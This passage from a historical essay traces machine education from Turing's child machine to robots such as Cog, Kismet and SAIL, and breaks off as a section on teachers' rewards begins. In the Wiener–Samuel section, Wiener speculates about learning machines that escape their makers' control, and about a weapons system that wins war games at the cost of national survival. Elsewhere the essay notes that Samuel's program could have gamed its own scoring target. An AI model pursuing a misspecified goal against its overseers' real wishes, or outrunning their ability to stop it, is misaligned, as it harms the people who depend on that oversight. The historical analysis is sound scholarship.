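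Turing's one suggestion for keeping control was to turn off the power at a strategic moment, which requires someone to recognise that moment. He did not connect this with the teacher's being largely ignorant of what happens inside the machine. Such a teacher can judge only by the machine's behaviour, which he can predict only to some extent. The mechanic could return the machine to an earlier state, but Turing gave him this power to repair faults in an experiment, and he too would have to notice that something was wrong.

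Turing may have had little reason to see the teacher's ignorance as a risk. In all these texts he was arguing against people who believed that computers could only do as they were told, so every surprise supported his case. He told Jefferson in 1952 that anyone who worked out a computer's whole behaviour in advance "might just as well do without it".

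## The first machines that were taught, 1951–1963

Turing left no record of having taught anything to an electronic computer. A visiting student at Cambridge taught one in 1951, and over the next twelve years people taught machines to run errands and to play noughts and crosses and draughts. Several of these people took the idea from Turing, though apparently not Arthur Samuel, whose draughts program became the best known.

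### A talk, a letter and a wartime discussion club

In December 1950 Turing gave a talk called "Educating a Digital Computer" to the Ratio Club, which met for dinner at a London hospital several times a year. In *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises*, Boden describes the club as about twenty people from neurology, physiology, mathematics and engineering, who barred professors so that everyone could speculate freely. Ashby was a member, and Turing soon joined. The title of his talk fits the last section of the paper he had published two months earlier.

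Another member, the physiologist William Grey Walter, built a learning machine in 1950 that was closer to Pavlov's work than to Turing's. His circuit, CORA, learned which events go together, without needing a teacher's approval. If two signals repeatedly reached it in quick succession, and only the later one naturally produced a response, CORA came to respond to the earlier one even when it came alone. Connected to one of Walter's small wheeled robots, it could make the robot come to a whistle that he had often blown just before a flash of light. Hartree had speculated about this kind of conditioned reflex in 1949.

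Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher who was writing a program to play draughts, wrote to Turing straight after Turing's BBC talk of 15 May 1951. His copy of the letter, which the Bodleian Library catalogues as *Strachey's letter to A.M. Turing, 1951*, covers thinking machines in general, the Manchester computer and changes to the draughts program. Proudfoot quotes Strachey's opinion that Turing's comparison with teaching a child was "absolutely fundamental". Strachey thought the first task was to get a machine to learn as a child does, with a teacher's help. He thought it should also learn from experience without a teacher, and he had "the glimmerings of an idea" of how it might do so. His own draughts program looked ahead for good moves but did not learn.

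Donald Michie dated the idea much earlier. He recalled that during the war he, Turing and the statistician Jack Good had formed "a sort of discussion club" at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, around Turing's "astonishing 'child machine' concept". He said the idea gripped him, and he resolved to devote his life to machine intelligence as soon as that became feasible. If Michie remembered correctly, Turing was thinking about educating machines before he had heard from either Ashby or Hartree about it. But the earliest surviving mention of learning in Turing's writings dates from November 1946, and he did not use the name "child machine" in print until 1950. Michie may have attached the later name, and some of the later ideas, to less definite wartime conversations.

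Good (1962) later published his own scheme. He thought the main problem might be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more again. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected an explosive development in science to follow. Turing had also expected educated machines to outstrip people, but he had not suggested teaching them how they were built.

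### A child sent shopping

Anthony Oettinger came to Cambridge in 1951 for a year between two Harvard degrees. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) uses Oettinger's letters to show how directly Turing influenced him. By mid-October his supervisor, Maurice Wilkes, had introduced him to Turing's 1950 paper, which Oettinger found "funny as hell in parts". He then wrote two learning programs for the EDSAC, Cambridge's stored-program computer, and described them in *Programming a digital computer to learn* (Oettinger, 1952).

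Oettinger called one of his programs a child machine and compared its behaviour to that of "a small child sent on a shopping tour". Its world consisted of eight shops and the articles they sold, all represented by numbers in the computer's memory. When Oettinger sent the program out for an article it had not met before, it tried shops at random until it found the article, and memorised a few of the other things each shop stocked. When sent for the same article again, it went directly to the right shop. It could also go directly to the right shop for an article it had noticed while looking for something else.

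Suppose that one of eight shops sells candles and that the program never tries the same shop twice on one errand. The first errand for candles takes four and a half visits on average, and each later one takes a single visit. The program improves without rewards, by learning from what Turing had listed as "other experience" and then left out of his plan.

Oettinger claimed that the shopping program could pass a restricted version of Turing's imitation game in which the interrogator may ask only one question: "In what shop may article j be found?" This is true, but a printed shopping directory would give the same information, and the interrogator could not tell which answers the program had learned and which somebody had typed in. Oettinger himself thought the restriction showed how limited the program was.

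Oettinger attempted something more general with his response-learning program, which took up most of the paper. The user entered a number as a stimulus, and the program replied with another number. The user then entered a third number to express approval or disapproval. Approval made the program more likely to give the same reply to that stimulus again, and disapproval made it less likely. After enough repetitions, the reply became what Oettinger called a habit. Oettinger did not build a particular task into the program, so the user could choose which replies to encourage.

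In Oettinger's program, a stimulus produced a reply by pushing a stored value past a threshold. Oettinger added small random fluctuations to these values, so that even a trained program sometimes gave an unexpected reply. He pointed out that these mistakes made it possible to teach the program something new, since a teacher can approve only of a reply that the pupil has given. He also made the values decay, so that a habit slowly faded without practice. The P-type of 1948 had neither feature once the teacher had given pleasure, because that made its entries permanent. In 1950 Turing had written that learned processes must stay a little uncertain or the machine could not unlearn them, and Oettinger's program worked that way.

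The fluctuations and the decay may owe as much to Donald MacKay, a physicist and co-founder of the Ratio Club, as to Turing. In 1949 MacKay had speculated that a machine with a little random noise in it might have bright ideas, while one with too much might go insane. Oettinger visited him in February 1952, while revising his paper, and found him "very much interested in the same ideas". Oettinger most wanted to talk to Turing, but that spring Turing pleaded guilty to "gross indecency" with another man, and Oettinger wrote home about it with regret. Oettinger called the final version of his paper "somewhat pessimistic" and said he had hoped for better results. The copy of the article in the Turing archive came from the papers of Robin Gandy, Turing's executor, so it does not prove that Turing read the article.

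Andrew and Kathleen Booth, who built computers at Birkbeck College in London, included both kinds of program in their 1953 textbook *Automatic Digital Calculators*, under the heading "machine learning". Mendon-Plasek thinks they took their examples from Oettinger without saying so. The Booths compared training by encouragement and punishment to teaching a dog, which does not know what its trainer wants. They illustrated this with a program that begins by printing random digits and learns to print π.

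Under Turing's limit of one bit per signal, a pupil that cannot calculate π would need at least 333 rewards and punishments to learn its first hundred digits, since each digit carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The Booths wanted to use such training only to build up learning routines inside the machine, so that its memory and simple reasoning could speed up the rest of its education. Turing had also wanted rewards and punishments mainly for the early lessons.

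### Three hundred matchboxes

Michie had become a geneticist at Edinburgh by the time he built his own learning machine, around 1960, without a computer. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. It always moved first. Each matchbox carried a drawing of one position in which the machine would have to choose a move. There are 304 such positions if rotations and mirror images count as the same. The boxes held coloured beads, one colour for each square the machine could choose.

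To find the machine's move, Michie picked the box with the current position on it, shook it, and tilted it so that one bead rolled into a corner at the front. The bead's colour gave the move. After the game, he went back to each box he had used. After a win for the machine, he returned the bead and added three more of the same colour. After a draw, he returned the bead and added one more. After a loss, he took the bead away.

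Michie put four beads of each colour in the box for the opening move, three in the boxes for the machine's second move, two for its third and one for its fourth. A single result therefore changed the late moves most. This makes sense because a player who has lost is more likely to have gone wrong near the end than at the beginning.

The squares are numbered 1 to 9, row by row. The opening box has three colours, one each for corner, side and centre, because all other openings are rotations of these. In one game, the machine plays in the corner at 1 and the opponent replies at 2. The machine takes the centre, and the opponent blocks its diagonal at 9. The machine then plays at 4, which threatens to complete two lines at once. The opponent blocks one at 6, and the machine wins by completing the left-hand column at 7.

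| Machine's move | Beads for it before | Chance before | Beads for it after the win | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (corner) | 4 of 12 | 33% | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| 5 (centre) | 3 of 21 | 14% | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 5 of 13 | 38% |
| 7 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 4 of 6 | 67% |

This game raised the chance that MENACE would play these four moves against the same replies from one in 315 to about one in 33. A P-type would have fixed all four choices permanently after one pleasure signal, but MENACE can still play other moves.

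If the machine had drawn the bead for square 8 on its last move, the opponent would have completed the right-hand column and won. The last box would then have lost its only bead for square 8, and the machine could never have repeated the mistake in that position. The chance of a corner opening would have fallen only from 4 in 12 to 3 in 11. But its excellent moves at squares 5 and 4 would also have lost a bead each. MENACE cannot identify which move lost the game, so its learning depends on good moves losing less often than bad ones over many games.

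Michie was MENACE's opponent in its first tournament, which took 220 games over two days. After about 20 games, MENACE drew regularly. Michie then tried unsound moves to lead it into positions it had not learned to play, and for a while this worked. By the end he was losing eight games out of ten, and he gave up. This was a real success for a method of education, but the final score overstates MENACE's skill. Neither side can force a win at noughts and crosses, so a careful opponent would have gone on drawing. MENACE won because Michie was taking risks to beat it.

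Since each game has three possible results, the rewards and punishments can convey at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits per game, or about 350 bits in the tournament. Michie's moves also affected what the machine learned, because they determined which positions it practised. If he had always answered a corner opening in the centre, the boxes for other replies would have kept their original beads, and MENACE would have been no better at answering those replies than when it started.

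The machine closely follows Turing's 1950 rule for rewards and punishments, and its design settles how far back a signal should reach, which he had left open. Michie had known Turing well and later criticised hand-written expert systems for neglecting the child machine, so Turing's ideas probably influenced him, but nothing shows that he had the P-type in mind when he filled the boxes. MIT CSAIL's *Interesting Stuff for Download*, a list of historic papers, credits Michie's 1963 article on the game with introducing the term "reinforcement learning". The list may not be reliable on first uses, since it also credits Samuel with introducing "machine learning" in 1959, six years after the Booths used it.

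### A draughts player that practised against itself

Samuel began his draughts program in 1947 at the University of Illinois, for a computer that did not yet exist, and continued it at IBM. He gave this date in a letter that the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1979) kept among its computer files. The program first ran in early 1952. In 1955 he finished a version that could learn, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. Samuel (1959) described the results in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*.

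The program chose its moves by looking ahead, usually at least three moves, and scoring each position it reached. It then worked backwards from the scores to find its best move, assuming that its opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program. The score was a sum of features of the position, such as the difference in the number of pieces, each multiplied by a weight. Samuel tried two ways of improving it.

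The simpler method was rote learning. The program saved the positions it met in play, along with the scores it had worked out for them. Suppose it always looks three moves ahead. If a search ends at a position it has already scored this way, it effectively looks six moves ahead. Once it saves this result, a later search can use it to look nine moves ahead.

At first the program could reach a winning position and fail to win. Two kings beat one from almost any position, so once it had stored all these positions as wins, every move scored equally well and it could go on moving indefinitely. Samuel gave it "a sense of direction" by reducing a position's score slightly for every move needed to reach it, so that the program chose quick wins and slow defeats. The program also deleted positions it seldom used. Each saved position had an age that rose as play went on and fell whenever the program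 used it, and the position was removed if its age got too high. With about 53,000 positions saved, the program opened well and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better.

His other method, which he called generalisation, changed the weights. Samuel supplied 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, but he did not specify how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad. After each exchange of moves, the program compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If it had scored the earlier position at 4 and now got 9, the first score was probably too low. The features that had counted in the position's favour should have had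 more weight, and those that had counted against it less.

One such comparison proves little, so the program kept a running record of how reliably each feature pointed in the same direction as the correction. It gave the most reliable feature the largest weight and scaled down the others. A feature that repeatedly ranked last went to the back of a reserve list, and the program tried another in its place.

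For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights, so the pupil's teacher was a copy of itself. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, on the assumption that small changes could no longer improve its formula.

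In the first 28 games, the program learned fast but erratically. At least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with the opposite sign. Fairly good amateurs who played it after 14 games found it "tricky but beatable". Samuel found that bad play by an opponent often misled the program, so he made it change less when a position turned out better than expected. In the first 28 games of a second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, and the program learned much more steadily.

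Samuel concluded that after 8 or 10 hours of play, a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program. His detailed evidence comes mostly from Alpha's games against Beta and the opinions of human opponents, so it shows the program's improvement more clearly than the extent to which it surpassed him. The program still had odd gaps. After 28 games, the generalising version was good at the middle game but had not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner.

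Samuel's program also got round Turing's limit in a way that MENACE could not. A game of draughts, like one of noughts and crosses, has only three possible results, but by looking ahead the program found something to correct about twenty times in each game. These corrections came from the rules of draughts rather than from a teacher, much as Newman's chess routine found its own solutions.

Samuel wanted the formula to agree with its own later scores, but he noted that it could do this perfectly by measuring something irrelevant, such as the number of squares on the board. To prevent this, he set the weight for the difference in pieces himself and did not let the program change it. He called this term "in effect, one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed its sign, the program would have tried to lose its pieces and become better at it as it learned.

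Nothing in Samuel's paper suggests that he took his ideas about learning from Turing. He cites Turing for a different idea, that a player should evaluate only "dead" positions, in which no capture is about to upset the score. At the start of the paper, Samuel sets aside the plan of training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which is close to Turing's plan of 1948. He expected it to lead to general-purpose learning machines one day, but the networks people could build were much too small compared with an animal's. He preferred a highly organised program that could learn "only certain specific things". The studies of random networks he cites are American and date from the 1950s.

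There may be an indirect connection through Strachey. Samuel acknowledged that his basic program was quite similar to Strachey's, and they met in Cambridge in 1953, when Strachey was "full of ideas" for improving it. But in the 1979 letter Samuel claimed the learning as his own contribution and said, "I believe that I can claim a first for this." *A Checkered Past* (2019), a thesis on early game-playing programs, also calls Samuel's program the first machine learning program. Oettinger's shopping program had run in 1951, so the claim holds at most for programs that learned to play a game.

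Samuel later thought less of his method. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), a draft epilogue, he called the program's progress "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign of any merit in the procedure. Even players who were not masters had found ways to lead it into situations where it played very badly. People learn by experiment, by watching experts and by hearing experts explain how they think. Samuel regretted that his program had never had such explanations, and after some twenty years of working without them, he had come to want something like Turing's unemotional channel.

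### Wiener, Samuel and the genie

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had named cybernetics, used the draughts program as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He thought people inferred from this that a machine must always remain under their control. But programs that learned draughts could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours, and their opponents found them original in tactics and even in strategy. Wiener concluded that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

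Wiener accepted that people might in principle understand anything a machine does. But he argued that a machine works much faster than its makers can think, so they may understand what it is doing only after it has done it. Being able to switch it off is then not enough, because they may not know until too late that they should. Turing had written separately about turning off the power and about the teacher's ignorance, but Wiener connected the two and saw a danger.

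Wiener gave two examples of what might go wrong. In the first, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the second, a learning machine that controls weapons has to train on war games, because nobody could survive enough real wars to teach it. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared this with stories about magic that grants wishes literally. He argued that if people cannot interfere in time, they must make sure beforehand that the purpose they build into the machine is the one they really want.

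Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, on 16 September 1960. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, barring an occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or subsidiary ones that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. To believe otherwise, he thought, was to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Turing would probably have accepted the last alternative, since he suspected that nothing would remain of the mind once its mechanical layers were stripped away.

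Samuel was right about how his program worked. It changed its weights by rules that he had written, and with enough patience he could have worked out every change by hand. But this is Hartree's argument, and it has the same weakness. Samuel's paper describes the correct weights as "unknown and unspecified" at the start. He wrote a procedure for finding them, then had to watch the program to learn which features would get the most weight. Some of the results were unintended even though the computer followed its instructions correctly. During part of the second series, for example, a programming error stopped Beta from adopting Alpha's weights.

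Wiener claimed too much for the draughts program in a different way. The program could beat Samuel at draughts, but he still controlled it. It took about 30 seconds over a move, reported its best move and printed the leading weights at frequent intervals, and he could restore an earlier version by hand if the learning went wrong. He had time to notice that it was swinging from one formula to another, and he corrected this between the two series. Wiener's argument from speed applies only to a machine whose actions do harm before anyone can check them, so it does not apply to the draughts program.

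Wiener's advice about purposes does not depend on speed or on a machine having a will, and Samuel's program supports it. With one sign reversed, the program would have followed its rules correctly and practised losing. Samuel avoided this because everyone agrees on what it means to win at draughts, and because he knew that having more pieces usually helps. A factory owner or a general has no equally safe single measure of success. Productivity is generally good for a bottle factory, as having more pieces is in draughts, but the factory in Wiener's example went bankrupt by maximising it.

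Samuel did not change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981, long after Wiener's death, Samuel's *The Future of Automatic Machinery* described Wiener's later concern with automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as "largely unjustified", since computers had turned out to be a great benefit. Samuel was judging the dangers by what had happened so far. Wiener had written about learning machines in charge of weapons and factories, and by 1981 people had put such machines in charge of very little.

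## Hand-written adult knowledge and robot infants, 1958–2019

By 1980 Samuel wished he had been able to explain things to his draughts program. In 1958 John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, had proposed a program he called the advice taker, which people would improve simply by telling it things. He presented the proposal that December at the National Physical Laboratory, where Turing had designed the ACE, and published it as *Programs with Common Sense* (1960).

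### The advice taker

The advice taker stores sentences in a logical language. One routine draws the immediate conclusions from a list of these sentences, and the program carries out any conclusion that is an imperative. McCarthy illustrated this with a trip to the airport. Turing's homework machine of 1950 had much the same design, but McCarthy does not cite Turing's paper and may have arrived at it independently.

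1. The program knows that I am at my desk, that the desk and the car are at home, and that home and the airport are in the same county.
2. It also knows that people can walk between places at home, and can drive between places in the county once they are in the car.
3. The user adds that he wants to be at the airport.
4. The program deduces that walking will get him to the car and that driving will then get him to the airport.
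5. From this it deduces the imperative "go from the desk to the car, walking", and acts on it.

McCarthy's program needs to know much more about the world than Turing's machine does. Turing's teacher gives the machine an order, such as to do its homework, while McCarthy's user only states a wish and the program has to find the order that will fulfil it.

McCarthy's stated aim was still to make programs that learn from experience as effectively as people do, and he thought existing ones fell far short. Samuel's program could adjust its weights because Samuel had anticipated that kind of change, but it could never have discovered an abstract principle of the game. Another approach was to let a machine try out arbitrary programs or arbitrary networks of nerve cells. McCarthy objected that interesting behaviour is extremely rare among these, and that a small, sensible change in behaviour usually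 has no simple counterpart in the program. He compared this to heredity by blueprint, where a random change to the drawing would usually produce a wart or parts that did not fit together. The same objection applies to the P-type, because no single entry in the table corresponds to anything a teacher would recognise as a lesson.

He concluded that before a program can learn something, "it must first be capable of being told it". This is plausible for principles of draughts but too strong as a general rule. Nobody can tell a child how to balance on a bicycle, and Turing had pointed out in 1948 that people learn irregular verbs without being able to state the rules.

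The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in *Discussion of the Paper*, told the conference that the proposal belonged in the "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas", which Good had recently suggested founding. His main objection was that even a machine with countless millions of facts in its memory would have to pick out the few that mattered. He did not believe that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those relevant to a given problem and those that were not. The airport plan, for example, depends on the time of the flight, the distance and the speed of the car, and it might be cheaper to take a taxi.

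McCarthy replied that he had meant the example only as a way to think about reasoning. He accepted that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he expected the complexity to be easy to add once people had solved the conceptual difficulties in the small example. Bar-Hillel turned out to be closer to right on this point. McCarthy had sketched a way to find the relevant facts by filing them under the goals they serve, but somebody still had to write and file them.

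### A million axioms

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge for a computer. Encyclopedias leave this knowledge out because readers already have it. Examples are that people who die stay dead and that a glass of milk has to stay upright.

Lenat came to this from machine learning. In the 1970s he wrote AM, a program that started with elementary ideas about sets and looked for interesting new concepts. It reached prime numbers, but its discoveries then dwindled. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, argued that learning takes place at the edge of what the learner already knows, so a program that knows little can learn only slowly. They planned three stages. People would first write a broad stock of knowledge by hand. The program would then know enough to learn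 mostly by reading, with people helping when it got stuck. Finally, once it reached the limits of what people knew, it would make its own discoveries.

Turing had also hoped that the more a machine knew, the more easily it would learn, but he proposed to start with a machine that knew little and keep teaching it. Lenat thought that people would have to enter a large amount of knowledge by hand before this could happen.

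In a 1995 article on Cyc, Lenat reported that the project had taken about a hundred person-years and contained roughly a million hand-written axioms about some 100,000 concepts. That is about 40 axioms per person per working day. The writing continued for decades, and in a 2025 essay on the project's history, Yuxi Liu put the total at about 2,000 person-years and 30 million assertions. Lenat therefore came close to trying the plan that Turing had set aside as too slow, which would have taken 3,000 person-years.

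Companies and government agencies used Cyc for some specialised tasks, but its knowledge still came mainly from people writing it by hand rather than from its own reading. This counts against Lenat's forecast more than against his reason for it. A learner may well need to know a lot before it can learn quickly, but that knowledge may not have to be written by hand, one axiom at a time.

### Michie's complaint

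Cyc was the most ambitious of many hand-written systems. Muggleton describes programming by hand as the dominant approach to AI until the mid-1980s. Its best-known products were expert systems, such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections using rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The cost of involving experts in writing and maintaining large sets of rules became known as "Feigenbaum's bottleneck".

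Proudfoot reports that Michie objected that work on human-level expert systems neglected the child machine. Such a system is given an adult's knowledge of one narrow profession instead of learning it as a child machine would, so it has no general way of learning what it needs next. Claude Sammut (2013), in *The Child Machine vs the World Brain*, recalls that Michie always lamented how little attention people paid to the last section of Turing's 1950 paper, which Michie considered the most important part.

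The complaint was fair, but people wrote knowledge in by hand because an expert system could do something useful within a few years, and in the 1970s nobody had a child machine that could do much. Michie's own laboratory had some of the better ones. He and Roger Chambers wrote BOXES, a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart by trial and error, with rewards and punishments, but learning this did not prepare it to learn anything else.

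Programs that learned rules from examples did more to relieve the bottleneck. Ryszard Michalski's program of about 1980 learned rules for diagnosing soybean diseases from several hundred cases. Muggleton says that its rules could be more accurate than human experts, but Michalski and his colleague Chilausky compared them with rules that a plant pathologist had written down. The learned rules ranked the right disease first in about 98 per cent of test cases, compared with 72 per cent for the pathologist's rules. The pathologist could presumably diagnose better than his own rules, which suggests that experts can't put all of their skill into words.

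Michie also contributed to a development that took the field away from the child machine. He challenged students at Stanford to find a way of learning which chess endgames are won, and Ross Quinlan responded with the first version of a program that builds decision trees from examples. According to Sammut, such programs encouraged "batch" learning, in which a system studies a large collection of examples at once and usually learns a single concept. The child machine was supposed to learn one thing after another and use each in learning the next. Sammut points out that this creates a problem batch learners do not have. If an early concept turns out to be wrong, everything the machine has since built on it may be wrong too, and rechecking it all could be more trouble than tolerating occasional mistakes.

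### What a baby should not have to learn

Almost forty years after the advice taker, McCarthy returned to the education of machines in *The Well-Designed Child* (1997), this time to discuss what a learning machine should know from the start. Turing had hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism", but McCarthy argued that a child can learn about the world only because it is born with a good deal of mental structure suited to that world.

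His central example was the physical object. An object continues to exist when nobody is looking at it, and it usually moves continuously from one place to another. But its appearance changes from moment to moment, and the eye receives only patterns of light from its surface. A learner that starts with nothing but sensations would have to infer from these patterns that there are objects at all, and in a 2007 version of the argument McCarthy bet that this would be "a lengthy process". He wanted to build several other things into a robot child:

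- a distinction between how things look and how they are
- a readiness to sort things into kinds, such as lemons, whose members share properties that nobody has yet discovered
- an understanding that actions have effects, and that some objects are people with purposes of their own
- a way of working backwards from a goal to the steps it requires
- the ability to observe its own thinking
- curiosity about the right things

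The last item answers a question Braithwaite put to Turing in 1952, about how a machine would know which features of the world to attend to. McCarthy noted that, by Shannon's measure, the saw marks on his office wall contained as much information as the lunch menu, so a robot that simply looked for new information might study the wall all day. He thought people direct their curiosity partly by looking for more information about kinds of things they have already identified.

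McCarthy expected evolution to supply such structure because the main features of the world have not changed for billions of years. Evolution has had enough time to build in knowledge of them, and each animal would waste time by discovering them again. In a passage quoted in Sparks's *McCarthy* (2001), a student's commentary on the article, he wrote that actual attempts to build artificial babies "have always failed", and blamed their designers for starting from sensations alone.

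He relied on evidence from experiments with infants, including one that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke had repeated in 1993. Babies tend to look longer at things that surprise them. The experimenters showed two-month-old babies an object going behind a screen, and then a second object coming out the other side, timed as if the first had hit it. They repeated this until the babies got bored, while a control group saw nothing. Then they took the screen away and showed both groups two scenes. In one, the first object hit the second and set it moving. In the other, the first stopped short and the second moved anyway. The control babies looked at both scenes for the same time, but the other babies looked longer at the scene without a collision. They had apparently worked out that the objects had collided behind the screen.

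McCarthy concluded that babies have innate expectations about how objects move. The experiment does not quite show this, because a two-month-old has already spent hundreds of waking hours watching things move, but whatever a baby learns about collisions, it learns very fast and without a teacher. McCarthy challenged AI researchers to build a robot baby that could pass the same test "honestly", meaning that it could start out knowing about collisions and about hidden objects, but not about the two combined.

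Supporters of simple learners can accept that babies are born with some abilities. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), who sides with McCarthy, observes that virtually everyone now accepts that genes and experience work together, and that people are born with machinery for learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* notes that even Skinner assumed animals begin with a range of behaviours. A baby, for example, babbles before anyone has rewarded it for doing so. The two sides disagree about whether babies are born with knowledge of particular things, such as objects and people, or only with general ways of learning.

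Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, argued for general methods in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the subject into their systems. This helped at first, but each time, simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power eventually did better. He advised against building in ideas about space, objects and other agents, much the same ideas that McCarthy wanted in his robot child. He thought the world was too complicated for people to write down such knowledge well, and that they should build in only the means of discovering it.

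McCarthy's appeal to evolution partly supports Sutton's argument. Evolution found whatever structure babies have through a simple search on an enormous scale, with no understanding of objects to build in. McCarthy shows that such structure is useful to a learner, but not that people know how to write it. He described his own proposals as "just some ideas" rather than a sketch of a design.

But Sutton's examples mostly concern machines that can practise far more than any child. In 2017 the company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess, Go and shogi at superhuman level through millions of games against itself. Marcus argued that even closely related programs were not blank slates, since their designers had given them the rules and a sophisticated procedure for searching through possible moves. A robot that drops a cup can't repeat the experience a million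 times. Built-in structure can contribute more when experience is scarce, as it is for children and for language models trained on child-sized amounts of text.

### Cog and Kismet

Neither the advice taker nor Cyc had a body. Turing had considered a robot in 1948 but rejected it as impracticable. Some colleagues at the laboratory joked that he was going to "infest the countryside" with a robot that would "live on twigs and scrap iron". In the 1990s Rodney Brooks revived the idea at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) with Cog, a robot with a head, a torso and arms. It had cameras for eyes, and its brain was in a separate set of computers.

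*The role and nature of learning for an artifact*, a paper written at MIT while Cog was under development, describes the challenge as starting with an agent that has no behaviour, or even a body, and ending with something that behaves like a human being, "or at least a child". The paper deliberately counts any process that gives the robot a new behaviour as learning, including the design of its hardware. Cog would therefore learn whenever an engineer fitted a new part, which Turing would have called screwdriver interference.

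Cog did learn some things. Marjanović, Scassellati and Williamson described in 1996 how it taught itself to point. It first learned which eye movements would bring an object to the centre of its view. It then moved its arm, looked at where its hand had ended up, and used the error to correct its mapping from gaze direction to arm position. No teacher marked its attempts, because the robot could see how far off it was. In later work it poked at objects and treated whatever moved together as a single thing, which let it distinguish a toy from the table beneath it. Its designers had to build in the assumption that things that move together belong together, which is a small piece of the kind of structure McCarthy had in mind.

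People also trained Cog to reach for things and to play with toys. So many people took part that, according to Proudfoot, the engineers were often largely ignorant of what was going on inside the robot, as Turing had predicted teachers would be. But Cog's skills came from separate projects and remained separate, and the snowball effect did not appear. When MIT stopped working on Cog in 2003, it could not do most of what a two-year-old can do.

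Cynthia Breazeal, who had worked on Cog, designed a robot head called Kismet around the relationship between an infant and its carer. It had large eyes, movable ears and lips, and a babbling voice, and it could "smile", "frown" and look at people. Breazeal reasoned that adults teach infants by treating them as if they already understood, so a robot that drew out this behaviour would get better lessons. Visitors did respond this way, speaking to Kismet in baby talk, apologising for disturbing it and copying its expressions. However, its creators had programmed most of its drives and expressions, and it learned little from this attention.

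Proudfoot doubts that Kismet ever smiled, because she distinguishes the shape of a face from the act of smiling. A patient who bares his teeth at the dentist's request makes the shape without smiling, and a chimpanzee's bared teeth look similar but mean something else. In her view, a smile has to belong to a changing flow of expressions, come at a suitable moment, such as when meeting a friend, and fit what the smiler does next. A contented smile might go with settling back in a chair after finishing a job. Kismet's expressions were jerky and it had none of this other behaviour, so its "smile" was only a shape, however warmly people responded to it. She does not claim that no machine could ever smile.

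Breazeal acknowledged that Kismet's "emotions" were quite different from human ones, so she and Proudfoot disagree less than it might seem. Proudfoot's point matters more for teaching. A carer who smiles back at a baby reinforces a communicative act that the baby is beginning to master. If the robot's smile is not connected with anything else it does, smiling back teaches it nothing. In 2001 Michie argued that a teacher needs real rapport with a child machine, but people can easily feel rapport with a machine that has none, as they did with Kismet.

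A later robot, the toddler Diego-san, also had a convincing expression that it had not learned. Researchers working with Javier Movellan in San Diego found that four-month-old infants time their smiles to get the most smiling from their mothers while smiling as little as possible themselves. The researchers programmed this timing, which the infants had presumably discovered for themselves, into Diego-san, and people reacted to the robot's smile as they would to an infant's.

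### Robots with no assigned task

In January 2001 Weng, McClelland, Pentland and colleagues proposed a research programme in *Science*, in a paper titled *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*. They argued that engineers had normally chosen a task, worked out how to represent it, and written a program for it, even if the program then learned some of the details. In their scheme the engineer designs a body and a general "developmental program" without knowing what tasks the robot will face. Switching the robot on counts as its birth. After that, people may teach it only through its senses and movements, and may not directly change what it has learned.

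This is close to Turing's 1951 rules for the schoolmaster and the mechanic, but Turing only wanted to prevent cheating in a demonstration. Weng and his colleagues thought a general learner had to work this way, because an engineer who doesn't know the task can't design a representation for it.

Weng tried the approach at Michigan State University with a robot called SAIL. A trainer steered it along corridors by pushing it, and it later found its own way through them. It also learned to recognise objects and respond to some spoken commands. The same program learned all of this from a human teacher, but the lessons were very simple, and no developmental robot of the period progressed from them to anything like conversation. McCarthy would have blamed a lack of innate structure, and Sutton a lack of computing power and experience. The robots lacked all of these, so their results can't show which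 explanation is right.

### What teachers mean by a reward

A scheme of rewards and punishments makes assumptions about the teacher as well as the pupil. Turing's 1950 rule assumes that the teacher rewards events he wants repeated, after they happen. Breazeal and her student Andrea Thomaz used a computer game called Sophie's Kitchen to test whether people do this, and analysed it in *Teachable Robots* (2008).

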